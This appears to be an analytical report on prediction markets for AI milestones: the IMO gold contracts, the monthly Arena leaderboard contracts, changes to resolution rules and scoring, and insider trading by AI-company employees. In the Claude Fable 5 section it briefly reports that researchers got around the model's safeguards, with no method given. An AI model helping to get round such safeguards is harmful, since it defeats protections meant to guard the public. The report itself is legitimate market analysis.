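### The announcement and the payout

OpenAI published its result on 19 July. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reports that OpenAI had not entered the contest and had tested its model on the problems itself, while the IMO certified Google's result. Three former medallists graded OpenAI's answers. Dawn quotes the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirming Google's 35 points.

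The market on the bet went to 93% after OpenAI's post. The other seven points mostly reflected the risk that the result would not count, since one commenter thought it did not yet meet the standards of the bet. Christiano had already agreed to accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible, as long as the system was built before the contest, kept to the time limits and submitted one final proof per problem. He confirmed the result and the market settled Yes. A version of the market with cash prizes had apparently ended without a result on 9 December 2024, long before the contest.

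The stricter market's conditions were met as well. But several other questions with similar titles gave a different answer to the same event.

| Question | What had to happen | Earlier price or forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold, the bet | Christiano or Yudkowsky acknowledges a gold | 45% | Yes |
| Manifold, publicly accessible AI | Outsiders could use the model before the contest | | No |
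| Polymarket, 2025 | Gold shown by one of two prize bodies | | Last trades at 0.1 cents for Yes |
| Kalshi, before 2026 | Gold verified by the same organisations | 30 cents | Rules point to No |
| Metaculus, open-source AI | Gold by an open-source system | 2026 (median) | Stayed open |

The Manifold market *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) resolved No on 29 July. One user objected that a new paper reported gold-level answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was already public before the exam. The market's creator replied that the researchers had given the model hints and sampled it many times. Anyone who knows the solutions can steer a model towards them, so a result produced after the exam is hard to trust even if the model predates the exam.

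Metaculus forecasters had been too optimistic on the same kind of question. In March 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?* (2024) was December 2025, based on only 21 forecasters. The IMO takes place each July, so if the rules require success at the contest itself, the median implies about a 50% chance of gold by July 2025.

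### A million dollars on two prize bodies

Polymarket's contract was by far the largest of these in real money. Struct, a site that displays Polymarket trades, lists 929 traders and a volume of $1 million. Under the first sentence of its rules, the contract would pay if "any AI gets a gold medal" by the end of 2025. The rules then listed two sources, the IMO Grand Challenge and the Artificial Intelligence Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO). Yes last traded at 0.1 cents and No at 99.9 cents, so by the end traders were almost certain that the July golds did not count.

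This is because OpenAI and Google had not met either body's conditions. The Grand Challenge required developers to release the AI as open source before the first day of the IMO, a condition that Yudkowsky had called a "foolish little real-world obstacle" in 2021. The AIMO Prize, a $10 million fund, exists to encourage a publicly shared model. Its grand prize is for performance in a competition that AIMO has approved, and winners must follow its rules on sharing.

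Willison (2025) reports that in November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of DeepSeekMath-V2, which had reached a gold-level score on the 2025 IMO problems. The release came before the market's deadline but did not lead to a Yes resolution, because the model had not achieved that score in an AIMO-approved competition.

Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?* also relied on the Grand Challenge, along with XTX Markets, the trading firm behind the AIMO Prize. Its volume was only $88,019. Its price of 30 cents looked like a much more sceptical forecast than Manifold's. One trader on the stricter Manifold market cited the gap between 30% and 70%, and another replied that the cash markets were probably about open-source AI.

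That reply was nearly right, and the resolution-risk formula explains the gap. If the chance of a gold was 70% and nothing else could trigger a payout, a price of 30 cents implies a 43% chance that a gold would count. Cash traders were therefore not necessarily more sceptical about AI. They seem to have noticed the problem with the rules, but they underestimated it, since none of the golds counted.

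The forecast for the prize itself was lower still. By July 2025, Metaculus' *In what year will the XTX AI International Math Olympiad main prize* (2023) gave 17% to 2025 and 32% to 2026. This was the question that Polymarket's named sources would actually decide. For the same reason, the Metaculus question on open-source AI stayed open after the July golds, with a later estimate of August 2026.

### The 2026 contract

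Polymarket opened a new contract for 2026, *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026?*, with the same wording and the same two sources. Its price was 61% in mid-May. In early June, Struct recorded a rise from 70 to 82 cents.

That rise involved very little money. The contract's total volume was about $6,000, and the first trades at 81 cents totaled about $31. One account then took the No side of nearly every trade, usually at 18 cents.

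By then almost nobody doubted that an AI could reach gold level, so the price mainly reflected whether traders expected such a score to count under the contract's rules. If the chance of a gold-level score in 2026 was 99% and nothing else could trigger a payout, a price of 82 cents implies an 83% chance that the score would count. Traders had put that chance at practically zero in the 2025 contract, which had the same wording.

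There were two ways for the 2026 contract to pay. AIMO might award its grand prize by December, or Polymarket might accept a laboratory's result without a prize. If the Metaculus forecast of 32% for the prize was still right, then

0.82 = 0.32 + 0.68 × c

where c is the chance that Polymarket would accept a result without a prize. This gives a c of about 74%, which is difficult to reconcile with the 2025 contract. DeepSeek's open model had made the prize more likely since that forecast, but even at 60% for the prize, c would have to be 55%.

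Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* on 22 July 2026 that a model from the Chinese social media company RedNote had scored 42 out of 42. Estado de Minas also reported a perfect AI score a day later, in *IA alcança humanos e gabarita Olimpíada Internacional de Matemática* (2026). In April, traders in Manifold's market *Open-Source AI model gets perfect IMO 2026 score?* had put the probability of a perfect score by a model with published weights at 43%.

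The perfect scores removed the uncertainty about ability but left the uncertainty about Polymarket's rules. With P(event) equal to 1, the formula reduces to

P(contract pays) = P(counted | event)

The correct price could therefore be anywhere from near zero to near $1, depending on AIMO's decisions and on how Polymarket's settlement process treats the first sentence of the rules. Trading remained light, with a total volume of only $10,014 by August, according to *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026* (2025). The contract runs until 31 December 2026.

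## Contracts on the leading AI model after new releases

The Olympiad produces one result a year, but Polymarket and Kalshi settle contracts on the leading AI model every month. These contracts are also traded more heavily, with a volume of $36 million on Polymarket's December 2025 contract compared with $1 million on its contract for the 2025 Olympiad. Even so, there have been few chances to see how traders handle a surprise, because one company often keeps the lead for months.

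### The monthly contracts

Polymarket and Kalshi both settle these contracts from the Arena leaderboard on the last day of the month, but they use different columns of it. Both offer contracts on companies, and Kalshi also runs a monthly market on the exact model. Polymarket opens contracts months ahead, while Kalshi opens each one on the first of the month. The contracts date back to at least January 2025, when Mousterou (2025) recorded prices of 83% for Google's Gemini and 13% for ChatGPT.

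The table gives the winners and volumes listed in *Predictions on Best AI Model for April*, a page on DeFi Rate, a site that compares betting platforms. Anthropic makes the Claude models.

| Month | Winning company | Winning model | Polymarket volume | Kalshi volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | $7.5M | $291,000 |
| September 2025 | Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | $2.9M | $92,000 |
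| October 2025 | Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | $4.7M | $279,000 |
| November 2025 | Google | Gemini 3 Pro | | $810,000 |
| December 2025 | Google | Gemini 3 Pro | $36.3M | $471,000 |
| January 2026 | Google | Gemini 3 Pro | $29.0M | $1.5M |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | $21.7M | $2.5M |
| March 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 Thinking | $10.4M or $16.2M | $559,000 |

These figures are rough. DeFi Rate gives two different volumes for March and two different prices for Anthropic at the start of April, 54% and 95%. However, its August total matches the $7.5 million in Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of August?*, which tracks Polymarket.

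Trading volume is a poor measure of how much thought went into a price. It was highest in December and January, when nobody seriously threatened Google, and about a fifth as high in August, when OpenAI did. Much of the trading is in contracts on companies with almost no chance of winning. On 4 June 2026, Accrue showed $8.0 million of trading on the end-of-June contracts, of which $1.2 million was on xAI at a price of 0.7%. Much of the volume is also the same money traded repeatedly. According to CryptoSlate's *Which company has best AI model end of June?* (2026), volume had reached $15.4 million by 17 June, but open positions were worth $876,000.

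The average trade is small. Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of June?* lists 7,380 traders and 127,002 transactions in the first $5 million of volume, or about $39 per transaction.

Anthropic's price also went to 100% in April 2026, making nine consecutive monthly results with only one change of leading company. That is far too few to establish whether the prices are calibrated.

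### GPT-5 and a price of 73%

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. *Will GPT-5 let OpenAI break away from the pack?* (Goldman, 2025) called it a key question whether the model would make OpenAI the undisputed leader again. According to DeFi Rate, the price of OpenAI leading at the end of August reached 73% on Polymarket, and the price of GPT-5 High, a version of the model, reached 32% on Kalshi. Google won both markets.

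Traders' records support the Polymarket figure. Accrue's *Will OpenAi have the top AI model on August 31?* lists one trader who bought No at an average of 26.8 cents, which implies a Yes price of about 73 cents at the time. Others bought Yes at averages from 16 to 52 cents, so opinion was unsettled.

The gap between 73% and 32% may not be a mistake by either exchange. The two prices may have peaked on different days, and the Polymarket contract covered any OpenAI model, not just GPT-5. If the peaks did coincide, though, traders were giving OpenAI's other models a combined 41% chance, which is high for a month when GPT-5 was the company's new flagship.

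OpenAI's loss gives the 73% forecast a poor Brier score of 0.53, but a single score is mostly luck, and the timing of the peak matters more. On launch day, traders had to guess how Arena's users would vote. A week later they could check the leaderboard, so a high price for a model that was behind would be much harder to justify. DeFi Rate dates the peak to the middle of the month, which suggests it came after traders could see the leaderboard, but that date is too imprecise to distinguish the move at launch from the move when the score appeared.

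### Releases that moved one contract but not another

Google released Gemini 3 Pro in mid-November 2025, and it replaced Google's own Gemini 2.5 Pro as the top model. The release didn't change the winner on Polymarket, where Google was already ahead, but it made contracts on Gemini 2.5 Pro worthless in Kalshi's model market. Those contracts had traded at only about 50% early in the month, according to DeFi Rate. Traders had evidently expected a new leader, so about half of the fall came before the release.

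The leading company changed only once in the series, during the February 2026 contract. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February, and it was first on Arena by the next day. Daily prices are too infrequent to separate the market's reaction to the launch from its reaction to the Arena score.

Scores can appear so soon after a launch because Arena lets some developers test models privately first. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a study of the leaderboard, found that one developer had tested 27 private variants before it released a model that ranked second. Someone at a company that tests models privately may know roughly where a model will rank before traders know it exists.

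In Kalshi's February market, traders had to pick the right version of Anthropic's model as well as the right company. At one point they put 85% on Opus 4.6 and 17% on Opus 4.6 Thinking, a version that reasons at length before answering. The standard version won in February and the Thinking version won in March. A forecaster who only wants to know which company is ahead should add the two prices.

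A release can also easily get credit for a price rise that would have happened anyway. DeFi Rate attributes Anthropic's rise to 93.5% in April to Claude Opus 4.7, which the company launched on 16 April. But the same page's table lists Kalshi's April market at 100% for Opus 4.6 Thinking, a model that had been out for weeks, so the new model apparently didn't take first place. Anthropic's price may have risen mainly because half the month had passed without a serious challenge. If the correct starting price was 95% instead of 54%, the price didn't rise at all.

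Launches by companies that are far behind have much less effect. 吳 (2026), in *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場*, reported that Meta's price for October 2026 rose from about 1.5% to 3.5% after it released its Muse Wonder models. The odds rose about 2.4-fold, so traders treated the launch as real but weak evidence. Google was at 70% by then, Anthropic at 23% and OpenAI below 1%.

### The launch of Claude Fable 5

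In June 2026 a launch, a new score and a suspension all came within four days. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version of its powerful Mythos model with safeguards that blocked certain requests. According to Kalshi's account of what followed, Amazon researchers reportedly got around some of the safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive alerted US officials. On 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Anthropic that export controls would bar all foreign nationals from using the model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic then switched it off for all customers.

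The effect on the end-of-June contract is hard to see without allowing for the calendar. Even without news, a leader's price should rise as the deadline approaches. On 25 April, 66 days before the deadline, Orrery's *Will Anthropic have the best AI model at the end of June 2026?* had Anthropic at 49 cents. Suppose Anthropic was ahead, its risk of losing the lead was the same every day, and it could not regain the lead in time. As long as it stayed ahead, the price with d days left should have been

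0.49^(d / 66)

The table compares this quiet path with the recorded prices.

| Date in 2026 | Anthropic's price | Quiet path | What had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 April | 49% | 49% | |
| 4 June | 80% | 76% | |
| 10 June | 91% | 81% | Launch on 9 June |
| 11 June | 84–85% | 81% | Arena score known |
| 14 June | 91% | 84% | Suspension on 12 June |
| 15 June | 90% | 85% | |
| 17 June | 92% | 87% | |
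| 23 June | 98% | 93% | |

Accrue's *Will Anthropic have the best AI model at the end of June 2026?* reports the price for 4 June, and CryptoSlate reports the price for 15 June. The passage of time alone explains most of the rise from 49% to 98%. The launch also contributed, as the price rose 11 points between 4 and 10 June, about twice as much as the passage of time would explain.

By 11 June the score was out. Polymarket Explorer showed contracts on the new Mythos model's first Arena score at 100% for at least 1530 and 0% for at least 1540. Opus 4.6 had stood at 1506 in the spring, so the new model was between 24 and 33 points higher, if the scores are comparable. Arena scores work like chess ratings. With a gap of g points, the chance that a user prefers the higher-rated model is

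1 / (1 + 10^(−g / 400))

which comes to between 53% and 55% here. A small advantage in the eyes of users can therefore be enough to win the whole contract, and a rival with a similarly small advantage can take it away.

Anthropic's price was six or seven points lower on 11 June than the day before, which would cancel more than half of the gain beyond the quiet path. The fall is weak evidence that the score disappointed traders, because one or two people could have caused all of it. The contract's volume was $1.78 million when Polymarket Explorer had the price at 91%, and $1.79 million when another capture of the site had it at 84%. Allowing for rounding, at most $20,000 changed hands in between. The price was back at 91% three days later.

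### A suspension that barely mattered

Anthropic's price rose from 84–85% the day before the company suspended its newest model, Fable 5, to 91% two days after. This makes sense because the contract resolves to the company that owns the top-ranked model on Arena, whether or not anyone can use that model. Arena might have removed Fable 5 from the leaderboard, but Anthropic had been the favourite before the launch and could have won with an older model.

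On 23 June, Polymarket Explorer showed a 98% chance that Anthropic would have "the best AI model" at the end of the month, but only a 17% chance that US customers would have Fable 5 back by 1 July. The 98% price was of very little use for working out which model a business could buy that summer.

Contracts on access moved much more. About a week earlier, Kalshi's traders had given a 57% chance that Anthropic would restore the model before 1 July, 67% before 10 July and 75% before 17 July. Polymarket's contract for 1 July rose from 17% on 23 June to 65% the next day. Also on 24 June, Orrery's *Will Claude Fable 5 be restored for US customers by June 30?* showed a gain of 37 cents in 24 hours. On 1 July, the day Anthropic restored the model, Orrery showed a restoration contract at 99 cents, up 75 cents in a day and due to settle two days later.

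These swings are large by the standard of the drift test. A contract with an earlier deadline cannot be worth more than one with a later deadline, so the 1 July contract must have been at or below 24 cents on 30 June. If the restoration counted, the contract's price went from roughly 17 cents to 65, then 24, then 100. The squared changes, in dollars, add up to 0.98, while the expected total for a contract that starts at 17 cents is 0.14. An efficient market would produce that much movement at most about 14% of the time.

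That is only suggestive, because the decision depended on talks between a company and a government, and a single report could reasonably have changed the chances a great deal. Some neighbouring contracts had also barely traded. The one for 29 June was priced at 36 cents after less than $100 of trading.

If "before July 1" excluded July 1 itself, the restoration came a day too late for the Kalshi contract priced at 57%, but in time for Polymarket's "by July 1" contract.

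Anthropic brought Fable 5 back with added safety filters that sometimes mistook harmless programming requests for dangerous ones, according to 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026). In late July, Orrery showed a price of 0 cents for Fable 5 being the best AI model on 25 July. But in August it led LiveBench's coding test with 85.99 points, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with 83.94.

Kalshi has nine contracts on which company will lead that coding test on 31 December. In late August, its traders priced Anthropic at nearly 60%. A panel of eight gave Anthropic a median of 35% and OpenAI 36.7%. The panel also gave a 9.5% chance to a company without a Kalshi contract winning, in which case all nine contracts would pay nothing.

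Under the quiet-path formula, a price of 60% with 126 days left implies that Anthropic had about a 3% risk of losing the lead each week, while the panel's figure implies about 6%. Arena traders' prices in April implied about 7%. The lead had changed companies once in eight months, which works out at about 3% a week, but with only one change to count, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from well under 1% to more than 10%. The coding traders may have trusted a two-point lead too much, or they may have known that leads tend to last longer than people expect.

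### Trading by AI company employees

Some employees of AI companies appear to have traded on what they knew about coming launches. OpenAI fired an employee, and its head of applications, Fidji Simo, wrote in an internal message that the person had used confidential company information on prediction markets. The company didn't name the person or describe the trades. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* reproduces much of the original WIRED report.

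WIRED also reported that Unusual Whales, a financial data company, had flagged 77 positions in 60 accounts as suspected insider trades on OpenAI events since March 2023, including the release dates of GPT-5 and the video model Sora. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its browser, 13 accounts with no trading history bet a total of $309,486 on the correct outcome. Drew's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* describes a smaller case from December 2025, in which several accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new model by 13 December. Four of them made over $13,000 in total when GPT-5.2 came out on the 11th.

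The dismissal is the only confirmed case. Unusual Whales looked for new accounts that made large bets, and such accounts rarely attract attention when they lose. The 13 accounts might also belong to one person. Still, so many first-time traders would be very unlikely to make the same correct bet within two days by chance.

The best-documented prosecution of an AI company's employee concerns bets on search trends, not AI results. In May 2026, US prosecutors charged a Google software engineer with using confidential company data to make more than $1.2 million on Polymarket, as Fortune (2026) reported. One bet was that a singer would become Google's most-searched person of 2025, an outcome most traders gave almost no chance, according to OPB's *DOJ charges Google staffer over Polymarket trades netting $1.2 million* (2026). Google put the engineer on leave and said it had cooperated with the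 investigation.

None of these cases involves a benchmark result or an Arena score, perhaps partly because a launch date is easier to bet on. Barring a delay, an employee who knows the date knows the outcome, but one who knows a private Arena score still has to predict what competitors will release before the end of the month. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) finds the same pattern outside AI. Of the documented insider cases on Polymarket, 87.5% involved contracts on whether something would happen by a certain date.

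This could also mean that insider trading on scores is harder to catch. A new account that bets on a launch the day before it happens looks suspicious, but one that bets on Google a week before a strong Gemini score seems to belong to an ordinary fan of Google.

### Faster prices or fewer traders

People who defend insider trading on these exchanges argue that prices exist to reveal information, and insiders have the best information. According to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*, Polymarket and Kalshi have courted people with inside knowledge on the grounds that their bets are a useful signal. Opponents argue that insiders win their money from other traders. If ordinary traders come to expect these losses, they will stop trading, and the price will then reflect little except what insiders choose to reveal.

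Both effects appear in a simple version of a model by the economists Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom. Suppose a contract has a probability p of paying, and a share m of orders comes from people who know the outcome. Everyone else is equally likely to buy or sell. A person who quotes prices can break even only by offering the contract at

p(1 + m) / (p(1 + m) + (1 − p)(1 − m))

since every buyer might be an insider. At p = 50% and m = 10%, this is 55 cents, and the corresponding price for sellers is 45. If insiders place 30% of orders, the prices are 65 and 35.

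More insiders make the price move faster. Raising the probability from 50% to 90% takes 11 more purchases than sales with 10% insiders, and only four more with 30%. But an ordinary buyer overpays by 5 cents per contract with 10% insiders and by 15 cents with 30%. If this drives ordinary traders away, the share of insiders rises and the gap between buying and selling prices widens further. Once that gap passes ten cents, Polymarket may also show the public an old price just when insiders are most active.

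The evidence doesn't clearly favour either side. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026), which covers 1.2 billion trades, finds worse Brier scores in markets with more "toxic" trading, meaning orders that tend to lose money for whoever is quoting prices because the other side knows more. That seems to contradict the idea that informed traders improve prices, but it might only mean that hard-to-predict events give insiders more to exploit. The paper also finds lower errors in markets with wider gaps between bid and offer, which it attributes to specialists dominating obscure markets while casual traders stay away. If so, losing casual traders may harm accuracy less than one would fear.

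Prices may become accurate without many insiders. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* reports the finding by Gómez-Cram and co-authors that 3.14% of Polymarket's 1.72 million accounts, or about 54,000, are responsible for most of the movement of prices towards the truth. The same analysis identified only 1,950 accounts that may have traded on non-public information. These counts don't measure how much money each account trades, but they suggest that skill and research can account for much of what people credit to leaks.

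How much a leak helps a forecaster depends on how early it comes. The bets on OpenAI's browser appeared in the last 40 hours before the launch. A more accurate price two days before a launch is very useful to a trader but of little use to someone planning for the year. A large bet could do more harm in a thinly traded contract. If a seven-point fall in Anthropic's price came with $20,000 or less of trading, a bet of $309,486 could overwhelm such a contract, whether or not the bettor knew anything.

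There is little sign so far that fear of insiders has driven traders away from these markets. Polymarket's monthly volume fell from December to March, but it had also been high when the outcome was least in doubt, and the June contract had passed $15 million by mid-month. *ForesightFlow* (2026) argues that the features that let Polymarket gather information from anywhere, such as easy access and accounts without real names, also make it easy to trade on secrets.

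The law has begun to limit this kind of insider trading. Dubach, in *The Absolute Insider Mess of Prediction Markets*, summarises the columnist Matt Levine's view that insider trading is wrong because it is theft, not because it is unfair to other traders. On that view, a launch date belongs to the laboratory, and an employee who trades on it is stealing even if the trade makes the price more accurate. Polymarket's integrity policy now bans trades based on stolen confidential information or illegal tips, according to VPNCentral's *Google Engineer Charged Over Alleged $1.2 Million Polymarket Insider Trading Scheme*. If the ban works, more of the price movement will come after launches.

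## Contracts and forecasts when the scoring rules change

The outcome of a contract on the leading AI model can change even when no company releases a model, because Arena keeps revising how it turns votes into scores. Since 2024 it has introduced style control, stopped showing tied ranks, discarded some votes and started counting others. Other organisations have revised benchmarks and risk ratings while forecasts on them were still open. These changes have had little visible effect on prices, but they matter more for who gets paid and which forecasters look accurate afterwards.

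### How votes become scores

*Does style matter?* (2024), by LMSYS, the research group that then ran the leaderboard, describes how Arena calculates its scores. Arena uses the Bradley–Terry method to find the model strengths that best fit all the recorded votes. It then converts these strengths to the chess-style points described earlier, with one unit of strength worth about 174 points.

Style control adds a term for how the two answers look. If model A has strength a and model B has strength b, the chance that a user prefers A's answer becomes

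1 / (1 + e^(b − a − s))

where s is A's advantage in style. In August 2024 LMSYS estimated it as

s = 0.249 × length + 0.031 × lists + 0.024 × headers + 0.019 × bold text

Each of these four quantities is the difference between the two answers' values divided by their sum, then normalised. Before normalising, the difference between a 520-token answer and a 500-token answer counts as 0.02, while the difference between 40 tokens and 20 counts as 0.33. A model that wins votes partly by writing long answers gets less credit for those wins.

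Length matters far more than the other quantities. If normalising gives each quantity a standard deviation of 1, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival wins 56% of votes between equally strong models. That is equivalent to a 43-point lead, which is enough to change the order of models with close scores.

| Model, August 2024 | Rank without style control | Rank with style control |
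|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 18 |

A contract on which company held first place would have resolved the same way with or without style control, but a contract on whether Grok-2 mini was in the top ten would have resolved differently. On hard prompts, style control also moved Claude 3.5 Sonnet from second place into a tie for first.

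Neither ranking is obviously the right one. LMSYS points out that a model that writes out its reasoning may produce longer and better answers, in which case the adjustment takes away credit the model deserved. A contract on the "best model" therefore has to specify which column it uses.

### The default view and the main contracts

LMSYS introduced style control in August 2024 as an extra view. It had evidently become the default by 26 August 2025, when LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025) announced that the search leaderboard would, as an exception, default to ordinary Bradley–Terry scores while the company studied how style affects search answers.

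Polymarket kept its main contracts on the unadjusted column. Accrue's *Which companies will have a #1 AI model this year?*, a 2025 contract, required style control to be "unchecked", and the monthly contracts followed the same rule. By September 2025, Polymarket also had a contract on the adjusted column, Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of September? (Style Control On)*.

Most of the money stayed in contracts based on unadjusted scores. In December 2025, when Google won both sets of contracts, the adjusted ones drew $2.4 million, according to Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December? (Style Control On)*, compared with $36.3 million for the main ones.

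Anyone who opened the leaderboard without changing the setting therefore saw scores that most of the money did not depend on. This might help explain the 73% price on OpenAI in August 2025. LMArena added GPT-5 to its text leaderboard on 7 August, the day of its release, so traders could see a score from the start. If GPT-5 did better with style control on, some traders may have bought OpenAI because they were looking at the wrong scores, though this is a guess.

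### From highest score to highest rank

In 2025, contracts on which company had the best AI model resolved to the one with the highest Arena score, with ties broken alphabetically, as in Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of October?*. Polymarket's weekly contracts still used the score column on 24 April 2026. By 1 May they used rank, with ties broken first by the score including its hidden decimals and then alphabetically, as Orrery's *Will any other model be the best AI model on May 1* shows.

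On 14 November 2025, according to the date on LMArena's blog, Arena began giving every model its own rank. This was a smaller change than it sounds. Previously, several models could share a rank when their scores were too close to separate. Arena now ranks models by score, so the rank and score columns put them in the same order, and it shows the uncertainty separately as a range of ranks each model might hold.

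The treatment of near-ties did change. If the gap between the two best companies is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20 points, they will show the same whole number about 2.5% of the time. The old rule gave all of these ties to the company earlier in the alphabet, and the new one gives it about half. In a two-company race, this moves the correct price by a little over one cent.

The June 2026 contracts opened on 10 October 2025, when Polymarket was still using the old wording. By mid-May, Polymarket's *Which company has top AI model end of June? (Style Control On)* had the new wording. A later copy, Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of June? (Style Control On)*, still had the old one. Polymarket seems to have rewritten the rules after trading began, and people who read them on another site may have seen the old version.

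The clause covering a permanent Arena shutdown has also changed. The June contracts would have used another source, but the December 2026 contract would pay out on "Other". This change is unlikely to matter, but a shutdown would now make every named company's contract worthless.

### Changes to the votes

LMArena filters votes whether style control is on or off, so even the "style control off" ranking is not based on a plain count of votes. In July 2025 it strengthened two existing filters. One limits repeated prompts and removes about 10% of votes, and the other removes conversations in which users tried to find out which model they were talking to. In September it began filtering out users with statistically odd voting patterns.

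Some changes took effect while contracts were open. On 12 May 2026, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons between two models, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). It also planned to spend the following month adding such votes dating back to March, so scores could shift while the June contracts were open. The votes were biased towards the answer on the left and towards models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena corrected for both biases by adding terms to the regression, much as it does for style.

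Arena described the resulting shifts as slight and said that a January overhaul of its data had barely changed the rankings. But two leading companies can be only a few points apart, in which case a slight shift can change which one ranks first.

A dispute has also arisen over what counts as a model. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of Llama 4 that it had customised to please voters. Arena said in a statement, reproduced in Willison (2025), that Meta should have made the customisation clearer, and announced new leaderboard policies. In July 2026 Arena recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards from votes cast since 1 July, the day Anthropic restored the model. This did not affect the main contracts, because the text leaderboard was not one of the four.

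Since 30 July 2026, according to Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026), a new model can also have a score before people have voted on it. Arena's AutoEval system trains a separate model to predict users' preferences and uses that model's votes to produce a ranking in under an hour. In Arena's tests, it chose the better of two models more than 90% of the time when they were over 10 points apart, and every time when they were over 15 points apart. This gives traders a useful first estimate on launch day, but it is of little use in a close race, and Polymarket's December 2026 contract excludes models that have only an AutoEval score.

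Arena's staff have valuable information because they know about a new method before traders do. The contract on the first AI to reach 1500 points, as listed by the crypto wallet Solflare, prohibits trading by employees of the organisation that supplies the scores.

### Kalshi's rules and Polymarket's

The two exchanges use the same leaderboard but read it differently. The table draws on DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November’s best AI model* (2026) and on Kalshi's contract terms.

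| | Kalshi | Polymarket |
|---|---|---|
| Contract names | A model | A company |
| Check on the last day | 10:00 in New York | Noon in New York |
| Style control | Off | Off |
| Column | Rank (UB) | Rank |
| First tie-break | Arena score | Arena score, with decimals |
| Later tie-breaks | More votes, then earlier release | Alphabetical order |

Rank (UB) is the best rank a model could have, given the margin of error. It equals one plus the number of models whose lowest plausible score is above this model's highest plausible score. Several models can share first place.

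However, this column does not change which model wins Kalshi's monthly contract. The model with the highest score is always first or tied for first, because no other model's lowest plausible score can be above that model's highest plausible score, and the tie-break then selects the model with the highest score.

Margins of error matter much more under Kalshi's *TOPAI* terms, which cover contracts on whether a company will have the top model on any day before a deadline. These contracts do not pay out for a tie. In July 2025, LMArena changed how it weights votes, which widened the margins and produced more ties. The change made such contracts less likely to pay out even if every model stayed the same. Under Polymarket's similar contract for 2025, by contrast, a company that tied for the highest score won.

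A hypothetical leaderboard shows how far the rules can diverge. Three companies have these scores on the last day of the month, and nothing changes between 10:00 and noon.

| Company | Score, style control off | Plausible range | Score, style control on | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 1519.8 (shown as 1520) | 1513–1527 | 1511 | 9,000 |
| Birch | 1520.3 (shown as 1520) | 1515–1525 | 1508 | 20,000 |
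| Cedar | 1517.1 (shown as 1517) | 1513–1521 | 1516 | 30,000 |

| Contract | Who wins |
|---|---|
| Polymarket monthly, 2025 wording | Alder, by alphabetical order |
| Polymarket monthly, 2026 wording | Birch, by half a point |
| Polymarket monthly, style control on | Cedar |
| Polymarket, any company that reaches first place in 2025 | Alder and Birch |
| Kalshi monthly | Birch's model, if Kalshi has listed it |
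| Kalshi, any company that reaches first place alone | Nobody |

If a batch of votes at 11:00 raised Alder's score by one point, Kalshi would still pay on Birch's model, but Polymarket's 2026 contract would pay on Alder. Someone who had bought opposite sides on the two exchanges to lock in a profit could lose both bets.

### Winners without a contract

The most expensive difference has been Kalshi's use of named models. In July, September and October 2026, none of the models it had listed finished first, so every Yes contract lost. In July alone, people traded contracts with a face value of $1.7 million. Polymarket's company contracts paid out normally, on Anthropic in July and September and on Google in October.

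Models that joined the leaderboard late are the likely cause. Claude Opus 5 joined the text leaderboard on 27 July, four days before that month's check, and one version of it won Kalshi's August contract. Anthropic added Claude Fable 5.1 on 2 September and Claude Opus 5.5 on 25 September. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon does not appear in Arena's list of changes up to 26 October, but LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena* ranks it first on the adjusted leaderboard of 28 October.

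Adding up the prices of the listed Claude models therefore gives only a minimum for Anthropic's chances, as DeFi Rate also warns. In three of the 15 months from August 2025 to October 2026, no listed model won. On that record, the prices of all the listed models should add up to about 80 cents at the start of a month, not a dollar. Polymarket avoids this problem in its own weekly model contracts by including an "Other" option for anything unlisted, as in Accrue's *Best AI model on May 8? (Style Control Off)*.

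### Prices on the two columns

If traders expected style control to change the winner, the adjusted and unadjusted contracts would have different prices. In May 2026 their prices differed only slightly.

| Contract and company | Style control off | Style control on |
|---|---|---|
| End of June, Anthropic | 69.6% | 67–68% |
| End of June, Google | 21% | 21–23% |
| End of June, OpenAI | 7% | 6% |
| End of May, Google | 7.5% | 10% |
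| End of May, OpenAI | 0.8% | 1.3% |

The June figures come from Polymarket's contract pages, and the adjusted May figures from Polymarket's *Which company has the #1 AI model end of May?*. The figures in the two columns may be hours or days apart.

Even with a small gap between the prices, traders may have expected the two contracts to have different winners. Anthropic was at 69.6% in one contract and 67% in the other, so its chance of winning exactly one could be anywhere from 2.6%, if it would almost always win both or neither, to 63%, if it could never lose both.

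The adjusted prices are also too noisy for a gap of two points to mean much. In the adjusted May contract, the three leading companies' prices added up to more than 102%. By mid-May, $1.4 million had been traded on the adjusted June contracts, but only $29,349 of that was on Anthropic, the favourite, while $412,801 was on Z.ai, which was priced at 1%. Accrue later showed Anthropic up eight cents to 74%, when trading across the whole set of contracts totalled $979 in 24 hours.

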